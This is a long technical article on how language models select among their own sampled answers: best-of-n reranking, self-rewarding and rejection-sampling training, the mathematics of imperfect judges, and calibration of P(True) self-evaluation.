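# Reranking, self-rewarding and rejection sampling: what a language model gains from its own judgment

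## What self-selection is and how its gains are measured

In self-selection, a language model writes several answers to the same question, judges them itself, and keeps the one it rates highest. This relies on the model's output varying between attempts. The model computes a probability for every possible next word and draws from those probabilities, so it can answer a question correctly the first time and wrongly the second. Developers use self-selection to return better answers to users and to choose material for further training the model.

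Both uses assume that the model judges answers better than it writes them. This is plausible for sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes less work than filling it in, but less plausible for trivia, where a model that does not know the answer has little to check a guess against.

### The procedure

In self-selection proper, the same model acts as generator and judge. As generator, it receives a question and produces N separate answers, or samples. As judge, it receives the question again with one or more of the samples and evaluates them without access to an answer key, test results or human ratings. Many papers call the judge a verifier, a validator or a discriminator. Some systems instead pair the generator with a different, stronger judge.

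A system that has to answer a user then returns only the sample with the highest score. This is best-of-n, a common form of reranking, which means reordering a list of candidates by a second score. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses no judge and returns the most common final answer among the samples. It needs answers that a program can match with one another, so it suits mathematics problems with a single result, but *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not carry over to tasks without one. *V1* also distinguishes self-selection from self-aggregation, in which the model merges several samples into a new answer.

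A developer can instead use the judge's verdicts to train the model. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer keeps only the samples that score above a threshold and trains the model on them as if they were human-written examples. In self-rewarding training, the verdicts supply the reward for preference or reinforcement training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did this with Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model to answer and to judge, using human-written answers and ratings that agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and scored each one three times. The researchers averaged the scores and paired the best answer with the worst, discarding the pair if the two tied. They then used direct preference optimisation to raise the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, and the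 resulting model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

Such a loop can stall if the samples are all alike, if the verdicts carry no information about quality, or if training fails to reproduce the quality of the filtered samples. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) isolate the contribution of the verdicts with what they call the generation–verification gap, which is the rise in average quality when a judge's scores filter or reweight a model's samples. They measure the gap before any training, because fine-tuning can raise a benchmark score merely by teaching the model the required answer format. The model is its own judge unless a paper names another.

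### The forms of a verdict

The verdict that takes the least compute is a probability, because the judge doesn't have to write anything. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability that the model gave to "True", which they call P(True). In a variant, the model first sees five of its own samples for the same question, so that it can compare the proposed answer with alternatives.

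A judge can also write a score. Yuan and colleagues used a five-point scale on which the judge awards points one at a time, the first for relevance and the last for expert quality. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total.

Written scores tend to be coarse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to score other models' answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. About 67% of the comparisons between two answers to the same prompt ended in a tie, and a tie for the top score leaves the choice to chance. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that ordinary scores tied 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. They instead average all the points on the scale, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.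 If the model splits its probability evenly between 14 and 15, the score is 14.5, so fewer answers tie.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers side by side and picks the better one. Landesberg tried both methods with the same judge on the same 7,000 pairs. Pairwise comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the judge's share of the possible improvement over random choice from 21.1% to 61.2%. The 7,000 include 500 pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which inflate the result. Comparing every pair among sixteen answers takes 120 comparisons, so researchers run tournaments instead. Song and colleagues use single elimination. Singh and colleagues match answers that have similar scores so far, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, and use between 16 and 48 comparisons for sixteen answers. Their judge rates both answers in each pair, and wider margins count for more.

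Joint scoring extends the idea to larger groups. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) have the judge score four answers at once. They then shuffle the pool into new groups, repeat the scoring, and average each answer's scores over the rounds. Three rounds over 128 answers take 96 calls to the model, compared with 384 if the judge scores each answer separately. Groups of eight need even fewer calls, but they increased the judge's systematic errors on one coding benchmark.

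All these verdicts can be biased by self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than other judges do. When Song and colleagues had models rate their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. In best-of-n, an equal bonus for every sample does no harm by itself, because it leaves their order unchanged. It does more harm in a filter with a fixed threshold, where it lets wrong answers through. It also creates ties at the top of the scale.

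### Measuring the gain

Researchers score the selected answers against a standard that the judge cannot see, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Four quantities describe the result:

- pass@1 is the share of questions that a single sample answers correctly, averaged over samples.
- pass@N is the share of questions for which at least one of N samples is correct. It is the ceiling for any selector, since no judge can find a correct answer in a pool that has none.
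- Selection accuracy is the share of questions for which the selected sample is correct.
- Headroom is pass@N minus pass@1.

Take an invented test of 100 questions with eight samples for each. Of the 800 samples, 320 are correct, so pass@1 is 40%. For 70 questions at least one of the eight samples is correct, so pass@8 is 70% and the headroom is 30 points. The judge picks one sample per question, and 52 of its picks are correct. Selection accuracy is therefore 52%, a gain of 12 points. The recovered share is the gain divided by the headroom:

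(52 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 12 / 30 = 40%

A judge that found a correct sample wherever one existed would recover 100%. A judge that favoured wrong answers would score below zero.

Random choice is the baseline for measuring gains. If three of the eight samples for a question are correct, a random pick is right with probability 3/8, which is also what that question contributes to pass@1. The same holds for every other question, so random picking scores pass@1 on average, however many samples are drawn. A judge therefore has to beat pass@1 before we can credit its choices with information about correctness. It can gain only on questions with both correct and incorrect samples. In the example, its choice makes no difference on the 30 questions with no correct sample, or on those where all eight samples are correct.

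Landesberg uses the same ratio, calling it "recovery", and explains why the usual check on a judge, its correlation with reference ratings, can mislead. The GPT-5 judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all answers, but the judge recovered only 21.0% of the possible improvement when choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge can track those differences without being able to identify the best answer to a given prompt.

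The recovered share should be reported with the raw gain, because headroom grows with the number of samples. If 32 samples per question raised the ceiling in the invented test to 80% and selection accuracy to 54%, the gain would rise to 14 points while the recovered share fell to 35%. Some headroom also comes from lucky guesses. Eight coin-flip guesses at a yes-or-no question almost always include the right answer, but that isn't evidence of a hidden ability.

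Current systems still have plenty of headroom on difficult tasks. Buvanesh and colleagues cite the Terminal-Bench 4 leaderboard, where pass@5 exceeds pass@1 by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Definitions of headroom differ between papers, though. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tests models on questions about videos, defines it as the ceiling minus the accuracy of majority voting. Headroom in that sense correlated only weakly with how much a judge added to voting.

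The outside standard is necessary because a judge will naturally approve of its own choices. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge selected among candidate programs. With a single candidate, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on real software tests. With sixteen candidates, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the selected programs' pass rate on the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

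### From parsing to self-judgment

Reranking is older than large language models. In the 1990s, parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, could already produce ranked lists of candidate analyses. Ratnaparkhi (1997), in *A Linear Observed Time Statistical Parser Based on Maximum Entropy Models*, plotted the accuracy that a perfect choice among the top N candidates would reach, an early measure similar to pass@N. In 2005 Collins and Koo, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, used a second model with 500,000 additional features to rescore a parser's candidates. This raised F-measure, which combines precision and recall, from 88.2% to 89.75%. Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, applied the idea to lists of candidate translations. Training on selected outputs also predates large language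 models. *Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (2015) recounts how McClosky and colleagues, in 2006, reranked parses of unannotated sentences and added the top-ranked ones to the training data. These systems relied on a separately trained reranker, as did the 2021 work that trained verifiers to rank language models' solutions to mathematics problems. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked the generating model itself to judge its answers, and two years later Yuan and colleagues used such judgments for training.

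### What a gain can reveal

These measurements test whether a model can recognise good answers that it does not produce by default. The same question arises for intended behaviour. A model might ignore an instruction in one reply out of three, or help with a harmful request, and still rate such a reply as bad. Its ratings then already partly reflect what its developers wanted, and they could guide further training where human ratings are scarce. If the model rates bad replies as highly as good ones, training on its own choices will tend to reinforce its mistakes.

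Selection gains bear on this because the procedure holds so much constant. In the invented test, the model, the questions and the pool of samples are the same whether the pick is blind or judged. The rise from 40% to 52% therefore comes from the model's verdicts, without any outside information. The inference is weaker when a second model does the judging, since the gain may then come from information in that model. Parsing researchers have faced the same problem, and *Improving Neural Parsing by Disentangling Model Combination and Reranking Effects* (2017) reports experiments meant to separate the benefit of reranking from the benefit of combining two models.

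Even with a single model, a poor judging prompt can hide a real gain. When Song and colleagues used the probability of the word "Correct" as the verdict, several medium-sized models, including Llama 3 8B, showed no gain on mathematics problems in some settings. When the judge reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, the medium-sized and large models always showed a gain. The absence of a gain is therefore evidence against the judging prompt used, and it becomes good evidence about the model only after several prompts have failed.

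Extra computation causes the opposite error. A judge that reasons at length may in effect solve the problem again and compare the samples with its new solution. The gain is real, but it may come more from the extra attempt than from skill at recognising good work. A fair comparison gives the generator an equal budget, for example to reason longer or to draw more samples for a majority vote. Singh and colleagues therefore add up generating and judging calls when they compare methods, and Buvanesh and colleagues count the dollar cost of every token the model reads or writes. Sixteen samples with 48 comparisons make 64 calls, so matching methods only on the number of samples omits three quarters of the calls.

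## The mathematics of selecting with an imperfect judge

An unreliable judge is still useful for selection if it favours the generator's correct answers over its wrong ones more often than chance. A short calculation then gives the size of the gain and shows when extra samples stop helping or start to do harm.

### The gap as a covariance

Song and colleagues treat filtering and reranking as changes to the probabilities of the generator's answers. The judge's score for an answer determines its nonnegative weight w. The selector multiplies each answer's probability by its weight, then rescales the results to add up to one. A filter gives weight 1 to answers above its threshold and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement training with a penalty for drifting from the original model corresponds to a weight that rises exponentially with the score.

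Let u be an answer's true quality, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The generation–verification gap is how much this reweighting raises the average u over all questions.

For a single question, write E[·] for an average over the generator's samples. Average quality is E[u] before selection and E[wu]/E[w] after it, where dividing by E[w] does the rescaling. The gain is the difference:

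E[wu]/E[w] − E[u] = (E[wu] − E[w]E[u]) / E[w] = Cov(w,u) / E[w]

The covariance Cov(w,u) is positive when answers with above-average weights tend to have above-average quality. Since E[w] is positive, selection raises quality on a question exactly when weight and quality are positively correlated over the model's samples for that question.

The gain is therefore zero if the judge gives every sample the same weight, or if all the samples are equally good. The gain doesn't increase if the judge can spot mistakes that this generator never makes, or if it scores every answer to an easy question highly. The second tendency produced the misleading correlation in Landesberg's tests.

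Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each question, they divide the gain by the distance between the generator's average quality and the best possible quality, and they average these ratios over the questions. A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so a half-point gain gives a relative gap of 50%. The recovered share is the gain divided by the headroom instead.

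### A judge with two verdicts

Suppose that 30% of a generator's samples for a question are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct samples and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 24% of all samples are correct and accepted (0.3 × 0.8), and 21% are wrong and accepted (0.7 × 0.3). The judge accepts 45% of samples in total, and 53.3% of those (24/45) are correct. The covariance formula gives the same result: the covariance is 0.24 − 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.105, and dividing it by 0.45 gives a gain of 23.3 points over 30%. The relative gap is 23.3/70, or one third.

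With N samples, the selector picks at random among those the judge accepts. The judge rejects all N with probability 0.55^N, and the selector then picks at random from the whole pool. Only 10.9% of rejected samples are correct (0.06/0.55). Selection accuracy is therefore:

0.533 × (1 − 0.55^N) + 0.109 × 0.55^N

This gives an accuracy of 30% with one sample, 49% with four and 53% with eight, after which accuracy barely changes. Pass@8 is 94%. The recovered share falls from 42% at four samples to 36% at eight, and it approaches one third, the relative gap, as pass@N nears 100%.

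Accuracy levels off because extra samples make it more likely that the judge accepts at least one, but don't change the proportion of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this proportion the precision ceiling. His selector returns nothing when the judge rejects every sample, which counts as a failure. Its accuracy in the example therefore starts at 24% instead of 30%, but rises to the same ceiling.

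The ceiling is easiest to calculate with odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds that any sample is correct, multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for incorrect ones. In the example, this gives 3/7 × 80/30 = 8/7, or 53.3%. Halving the false acceptances to 15% would raise the ceiling to 70%, while accepting every correct answer would raise it only to 59%. On a harder question, where 5% of samples are correct, the ceiling with the original judge is 12%, even though a large enough pool will almost certainly contain a correct answer.

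Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the same ceiling through ROC analysis, which describes a judge by its rates of true and false acceptance. The difference between the two rates is called Youden's index, and here it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. They study a selector that keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer, which takes 1/0.45, or about 2.2, samples on average in the example. They also limit how far the selected answers may depart from the generator's usual distribution. Once the limit is loose enough, loosening it further has no effect, and the distance from perfect accuracy settles at:

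0.7 × (1 − (0.30/0.45) × 0.5) = 0.467

Accuracy is again 53.3%. In their experiments with two Qwen3 models, the measured curves followed the predicted ones, including the flat part.

These formulas apply to one question at a time, and averaging their inputs over a benchmark gives wrong forecasts. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, pass@10 would be 96%, but the individual solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The judge's error rates can also vary with difficulty, so a forecast has to pair each question's solve rate with the judge's error rates on that question.

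Taking the majority of several verdicts from a noisy judge can raise or lower the ceiling, depending on whether the judge repeats its errors. If each verdict in the example were an independent draw, three verdicts per answer would raise the ceiling from 53% to 64%. But a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again. Suppose the judge always rejects half of the wrong answers and accepts each of the others 60% of the time, while its verdict on any given correct answer never varies. It still accepts 30% of wrong answers on a single try. With enough repetitions, the majority verdict accepts every wrong answer in the second group, and the ceiling drops to 41%.

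Iyengar proved that repetition lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. He found that panels of language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

### Graded scores and the top of the scale

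Best-of-n with graded scores is also a form of reweighting, but the weights change with N. If no scores tie, an answer that outscores a fraction q of the generator's samples has weight N × q^(N−1). With four samples, an answer with the median score has weight 0.5, and the highest-scoring answers have weights close to 4. With 64 samples, an answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of about 0.08. As N grows, the result depends on a smaller fraction of answers with the highest scores, where the correlation between score and correctness may differ from the overall correlation.

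To see how this can go wrong, let the judge from the example sort its accepted answers into "good" and "perfect". It still accepts 80% of correct answers, and it grades all of them "good". It still accepts 30% of wrong answers, but it grades 28% of wrong answers "good" and 2% "perfect". The last group might be fluent solutions with a subtle error. Correct answers still get better grades on average. If a developer uses the judge as a filter and keeps everything graded "good" or better, 53% of the kept answers are correct, as before. Best-of-n behaves very differently:

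| Samples | pass@N | Accuracy, two verdicts | Accuracy, three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 48% |
| 8 | 94% | 53% | 49% |
| 16 | over 99% | 53% | 44% |
| 64 | over 99% | 53% | 22% |
| 256 | over 99% | 53% | 1% |

Only 1.4% of all samples are "perfect" wrong answers, but a pool of 64 contains at least one 59% of the time, and best-of-n then always picks it. Iyengar proves that, in general, accuracy converges to the proportion of correct answers among those with the highest score that occurs as the pool grows. If a judge gave 10 out of 10 to 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the limit in this example would be 46%.

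When scores are continuous and have no maximum, best-of-N accuracy usually approaches either 0% or 100% as N grows. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. They work out the case where each group's scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies near μ + σ√(2 ln N), so the means matter most in small pools and the standard deviations in large ones.

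If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero. The two maxima draw level at roughly:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose the mean score is 1 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 7 samples if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. In the first case, the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time, which would be a respectable result in an ordinary test of the judge. That rate determines whether going from one sample to two helps, but it doesn't determine what happens with hundreds.

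If correct answers instead have the lower mean score but the wider spread, accuracy falls at first and eventually climbs towards 100%. With normally distributed scores the climb is slow, because the judge's chance of picking wrongly shrinks only roughly as a power of N, whereas the chance that a pool contains no correct answer shrinks exponentially.

Yano and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop sampling. They fit two normal curves to the scores of the unlabelled samples, assume that the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers, and estimate the crossover. The assumption fails on any question where the judge scores wrong answers higher on average, and we can't identify those questions from unlabelled scores.

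### How far best-of-n falls short

The examples so far assume that the judge's errors follow a known pattern. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead ask what anyone can guarantee from the average size of the errors alone. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between the judge's score and true quality over the generator's samples. Regret is the amount by which best-of-n's expected quality falls short of some better policy, such as one that returns only correct answers. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most:

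C × log(1/ε) / N + ε√N

C measures how rarely the generator produces the answers the better policy would give. If 30% of samples are correct and the better policy samples only from those, C is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The first term falls with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because a larger pool also brings in rare answers the judge overrates. Best-of-N can make any one answer up to N times more likely than the generator does, so a judging error that hardly affects the judge's average error can largely determine which answer is selected.

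The best choice of N balances the two terms, and the guaranteed regret then shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3). Cutting ε to an eighth therefore cuts the guaranteed regret only to a quarter, whereas an ideal method would cut it to an eighth. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly, so the slower rate isn't an artefact of their proof. Best-of-n nearly matches the ideal rate under the stricter condition that the better policy doesn't make any single answer vastly more likely than the generator does. The policy that samples only from the correct answers meets this condition, but N still has to be well chosen.

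They also propose a selector that doesn't get worse as N grows. It sets a cutoff from the scores in a first pool, draws a second pool, and accepts each answer with a probability that rises with its score above the cutoff. A separate setting caps how much more likely any answer can become, so drawing more samples no longer gives rare, overrated answers more influence. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as N increased, while accuracy under the new selector held steady. The best value for the cap depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

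These are worst-case results, and they can be far too pessimistic for a particular judge. The two-verdict judge in the example has a mean squared error of 0.27. With four samples, the second term already exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, so the bound is uninformative. The judge's actual accuracy rises to 53% and stays there.

### The model's own likelihood as the judge

A generator already computes a probability for everything it writes, and that probability can serve as a score without any judging prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) build a theory of self-improvement on this score in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They describe self-improvement as sharpening, which means shifting a model's output towards the answers it scores highest. Their theorems use the log probability of the whole answer as the score.

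Choosing the most likely word at each step can miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and then splits evenly among three continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. It starts with "No" 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Choosing word by word gives an answer that starts with "Yes", although the most likely answer starts with "No". Finding the most likely answer is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Calculating the probability of an answer that is already written is easy, so judging an answer in this sense takes less computation than generating the most likely one.

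The number of samples needed for sharpening depends on how often the model already produces its most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of 1%, it takes 100 samples on average to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with this figure, averaged over questions. Fine-tuning on the most likely of N samples comes close to that minimum. A reinforcement-learning method that deliberately explores unusual answers can need fewer samples when the model has a suitable structure.

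These results all concern finding the most likely answer, and experiments are needed to test whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from several models, including Microsoft's Phi-3 family and Mistral 7B, and kept the most likely one. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but it beat choosing the most likely word at each step for only some combinations. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases accuracy fell as N grew. One cause was that short answers have higher probabilities, so the selection favoured answers with too little reasoning. Majority voting and a length-adjusted score generally did better.

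They then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers. For Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy rose by about 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, compared with the original model choosing word by word. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each training run, so they are somewhat inflated.

### A guarantee for self-rewarding training

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to repeated rounds of training and presents the result as an explanation of self-rewarding language models. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers, and each answer's reward is again its log-probability under the current model. Training then raises the probability of the more likely answer in each pair.

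Their main theorem concerns the final model's top answer, meaning the one to which it gives the highest probability. The theorem limits the share of questions on which that answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is:

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of answer pairs per round, T is the number of rounds, and γ is the smallest log-probability margin between the top answer and the runner-up. The quantity κ₀ is large when the initial model spreads its probability over many answers, and c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to a top answer. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor initial model.

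This formula doesn't include true quality. Suppose the model gives 60% to a wrong answer and 40% to the right one, and each round squares these probabilities and rescales them, which is one possible update strength. The wrong answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The model has become confident, as the theorem guarantees, but its accuracy on the question has fallen from 40% to 4%. On a question where the right answer starts at 60%, the same three rounds raise accuracy to 96%. Training therefore moves overall accuracy towards the share of questions on which the model's top answer was initially right. This can be an improvement, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

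The theorem also doesn't cover judgments made separately from the model's probabilities. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the model scores answers under a judging prompt, and its scores can contradict its own probabilities, for example when it gives a low score to a likely answer. This can't happen in Fu and colleagues' theory, because the reward is the probability. Fu and colleagues cite the experiments' pattern of early gains followed by a plateau as support, but other mechanisms would produce the same pattern.

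Even as a claim about confidence, the benefit of repetition is small. c is a minimum that includes the initial model, and κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the initial model's top-answer probability, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks with repetition is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and adding rounds after the first can at most halve the bound.

### The objection that no new information enters

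In their paper on sharpening, Huang and colleagues raise an information-theoretic objection to all self-selection. By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A model's samples and verdicts all come from the same weights and random numbers unrelated to the question, so no amount of sampling, judging and retraining can give the model more information about the world than it had at the start.

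The objection is correct about information, but accuracy also depends on computation. The clues of a sudoku determine the finished grid, so the grid adds no information, but someone who has only the clues still has to work it out. Huang and colleagues argue that models also contain "hidden knowledge" that a single pass of generation doesn't bring out. The inequality limits what anyone could extract from the weights, and pass@1 may be well below that limit. The covariance is positive if reading a finished answer brings out some knowledge that writing it did not.

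The objection still applies fully to trivia that the model never learned, where the average covariance over many questions is zero. Repeated training also shrinks the advantage. As the generator learns to produce what the judge prefers, the weights vary less between samples and the covariance falls. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds. Hidden knowledge can also be false. If one misconception shapes both the answers and the verdicts, the covariance is negative, and a larger pool makes the model more likely to select the mistake.

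## Asking a model whether its own answer is correct

The simplest way to test a model's self-judgment is to ask it whether each of its answers is correct and compare its verdicts with an answer key. Many studies do this with P(True), and some report good results. But, as Landesberg's correlations showed, a judge can do well on this test just by recognising which questions tend to get good answers.

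### How P(True) works

Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True) at Anthropic, label the two options "(A) True" and "(B) False" and end the prompt just before the answer letter. They then read the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters.

A language model derives such probabilities from raw scores, or logits, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, use only the logits for "True" and "False", written here as t and f:

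P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(f − t))

Equal logits for "True" and "False" give "True" a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for "True" gives 88%. The model might write either word with or without a capital letter or a leading space, so the calculation uses the highest logit among each word's variants.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, instead ask the model for a 1 or a 0 and use the probability of the 1. The model has already processed the question and its own answer, so the judgment takes only about 20 more prompt tokens and one output token, while a sampled solution typically takes hundreds. However, the model can't reason in writing before it judges.

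### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 answers an 80% probability of being correct, about 80 of them are correct. Scores discriminate if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

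To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by their stated probability. In each bin they take the difference between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers. The average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

Rescaling a model's probabilities can repair calibration without making the model any better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and 0.4 to another 100, of which 40 are correct. The probability differs from the fraction correct by 0.2 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.1. A random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and ties with it 48% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. If a developer replaces every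 0.8 with 0.6, calibration becomes perfect but the AUROC is still 0.60.

Calibration matters when a developer applies a fixed threshold, for example to keep only answers with at least a 90% chance of being correct. It doesn't matter for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

### The original experiments

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Most of their tests used pure language models, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The short-answer tasks were trivia questions, arithmetic and story completion, and the tasks with longer answers were GSM8K maths problems and Python programming.

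The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the lettered options were shown, and also when they judged a single option from such a test as true or false. Their own samples were harder to judge. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Samples from smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify, probably because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible. These are also the mistakes it has to detect when choosing among its own answers.

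Showing the model five of its samples before asking whether one of them is correct helped considerably on the short-answer tasks, but less on code and GSM8K. In one example, the model is asked who the third president of the United States was, and its samples are Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. A model that sees this list can use the repetition as evidence, so some of the improvement may amount to majority voting inside the prompt.

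For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, which the researchers took as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. However, the comparison takes one random sample per question and drops the questions on which that sample scores below 50%, so accuracy would also rise if the model could recognise hard questions but couldn't distinguish right answers to them from wrong ones.

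In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned the largest model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. It separated the trivia questions it usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. The prediction is the same for every answer sampled for a question, so it can't help choose among them.

### Post-training and newer models

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, tends to make models overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why. It measures a model's confidence in an answer by how often the model gives that answer, whatever the wording. The model is calibrated if answers it gives 70% of the time are correct 70% of the time. Pre-training penalises any error in the probabilities that the model could easily correct, so this kind of calibration should emerge if the model can predict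 the distribution of its answers before responding. Reinforcement learning applies no such penalty. Written reasoning can also break calibration, because the model can't predict beforehand what answer the reasoning will reach.

Experiments mostly fit this account. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods for Qwen3-4B on seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning produced calibrated confidence, while reward-based training produced overconfidence. A round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that every base model it tested on mathematics was already overconfident, with calibration errors above 0.3, so post-training can't be the only cause. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made the overconfidence worse.

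Poor calibration after instruction tuning has another cause, specific to self-evaluation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies models' overconfidence in their own answers as a basic mechanism behind it. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when a user provides the same answer.

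Overconfidence need not harm selection. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. For a true-or-false verdict, this lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%, leaving the answers in the same order.

Recent measurements confirm that better discrimination does not always come with better calibration. Yeom and colleagues tested P(True) in six languages on ten instruction-tuned open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Average calibration errors on the three benchmarks were between 0.27 and 0.37. The trivia benchmark had the lowest accuracy but the best discrimination. Changing only the language of the judging instruction shifted the calibration error by up to 0.04, even though the answers were identical. Matching the answer's language to the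 question's improved discrimination on two benchmarks but didn't improve calibration on either.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.811 for Microsoft-Decision-1 on medical questions, despite a calibration error of 0.331. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had calibration errors of only 0.049 and 0.062, and tended to be underconfident. These figures use the probability of the chosen option, not P(True). GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol made too few mistakes on the examination questions to allow an estimate of their discrimination there, so tests of self-evaluation on the strongest models need harder questions.

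Models vary widely in how well they can tell their correct answers from their wrong ones, and more accurate models aren't always better at it. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 76.2%, but the lowest AUROC, 0.522. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.47 for P(True) on Qwen3-1.7B, slightly worse than chance. The paper suggests reinforcement learning as the cause, but the effect of training can't be separated from that of size using one small model.

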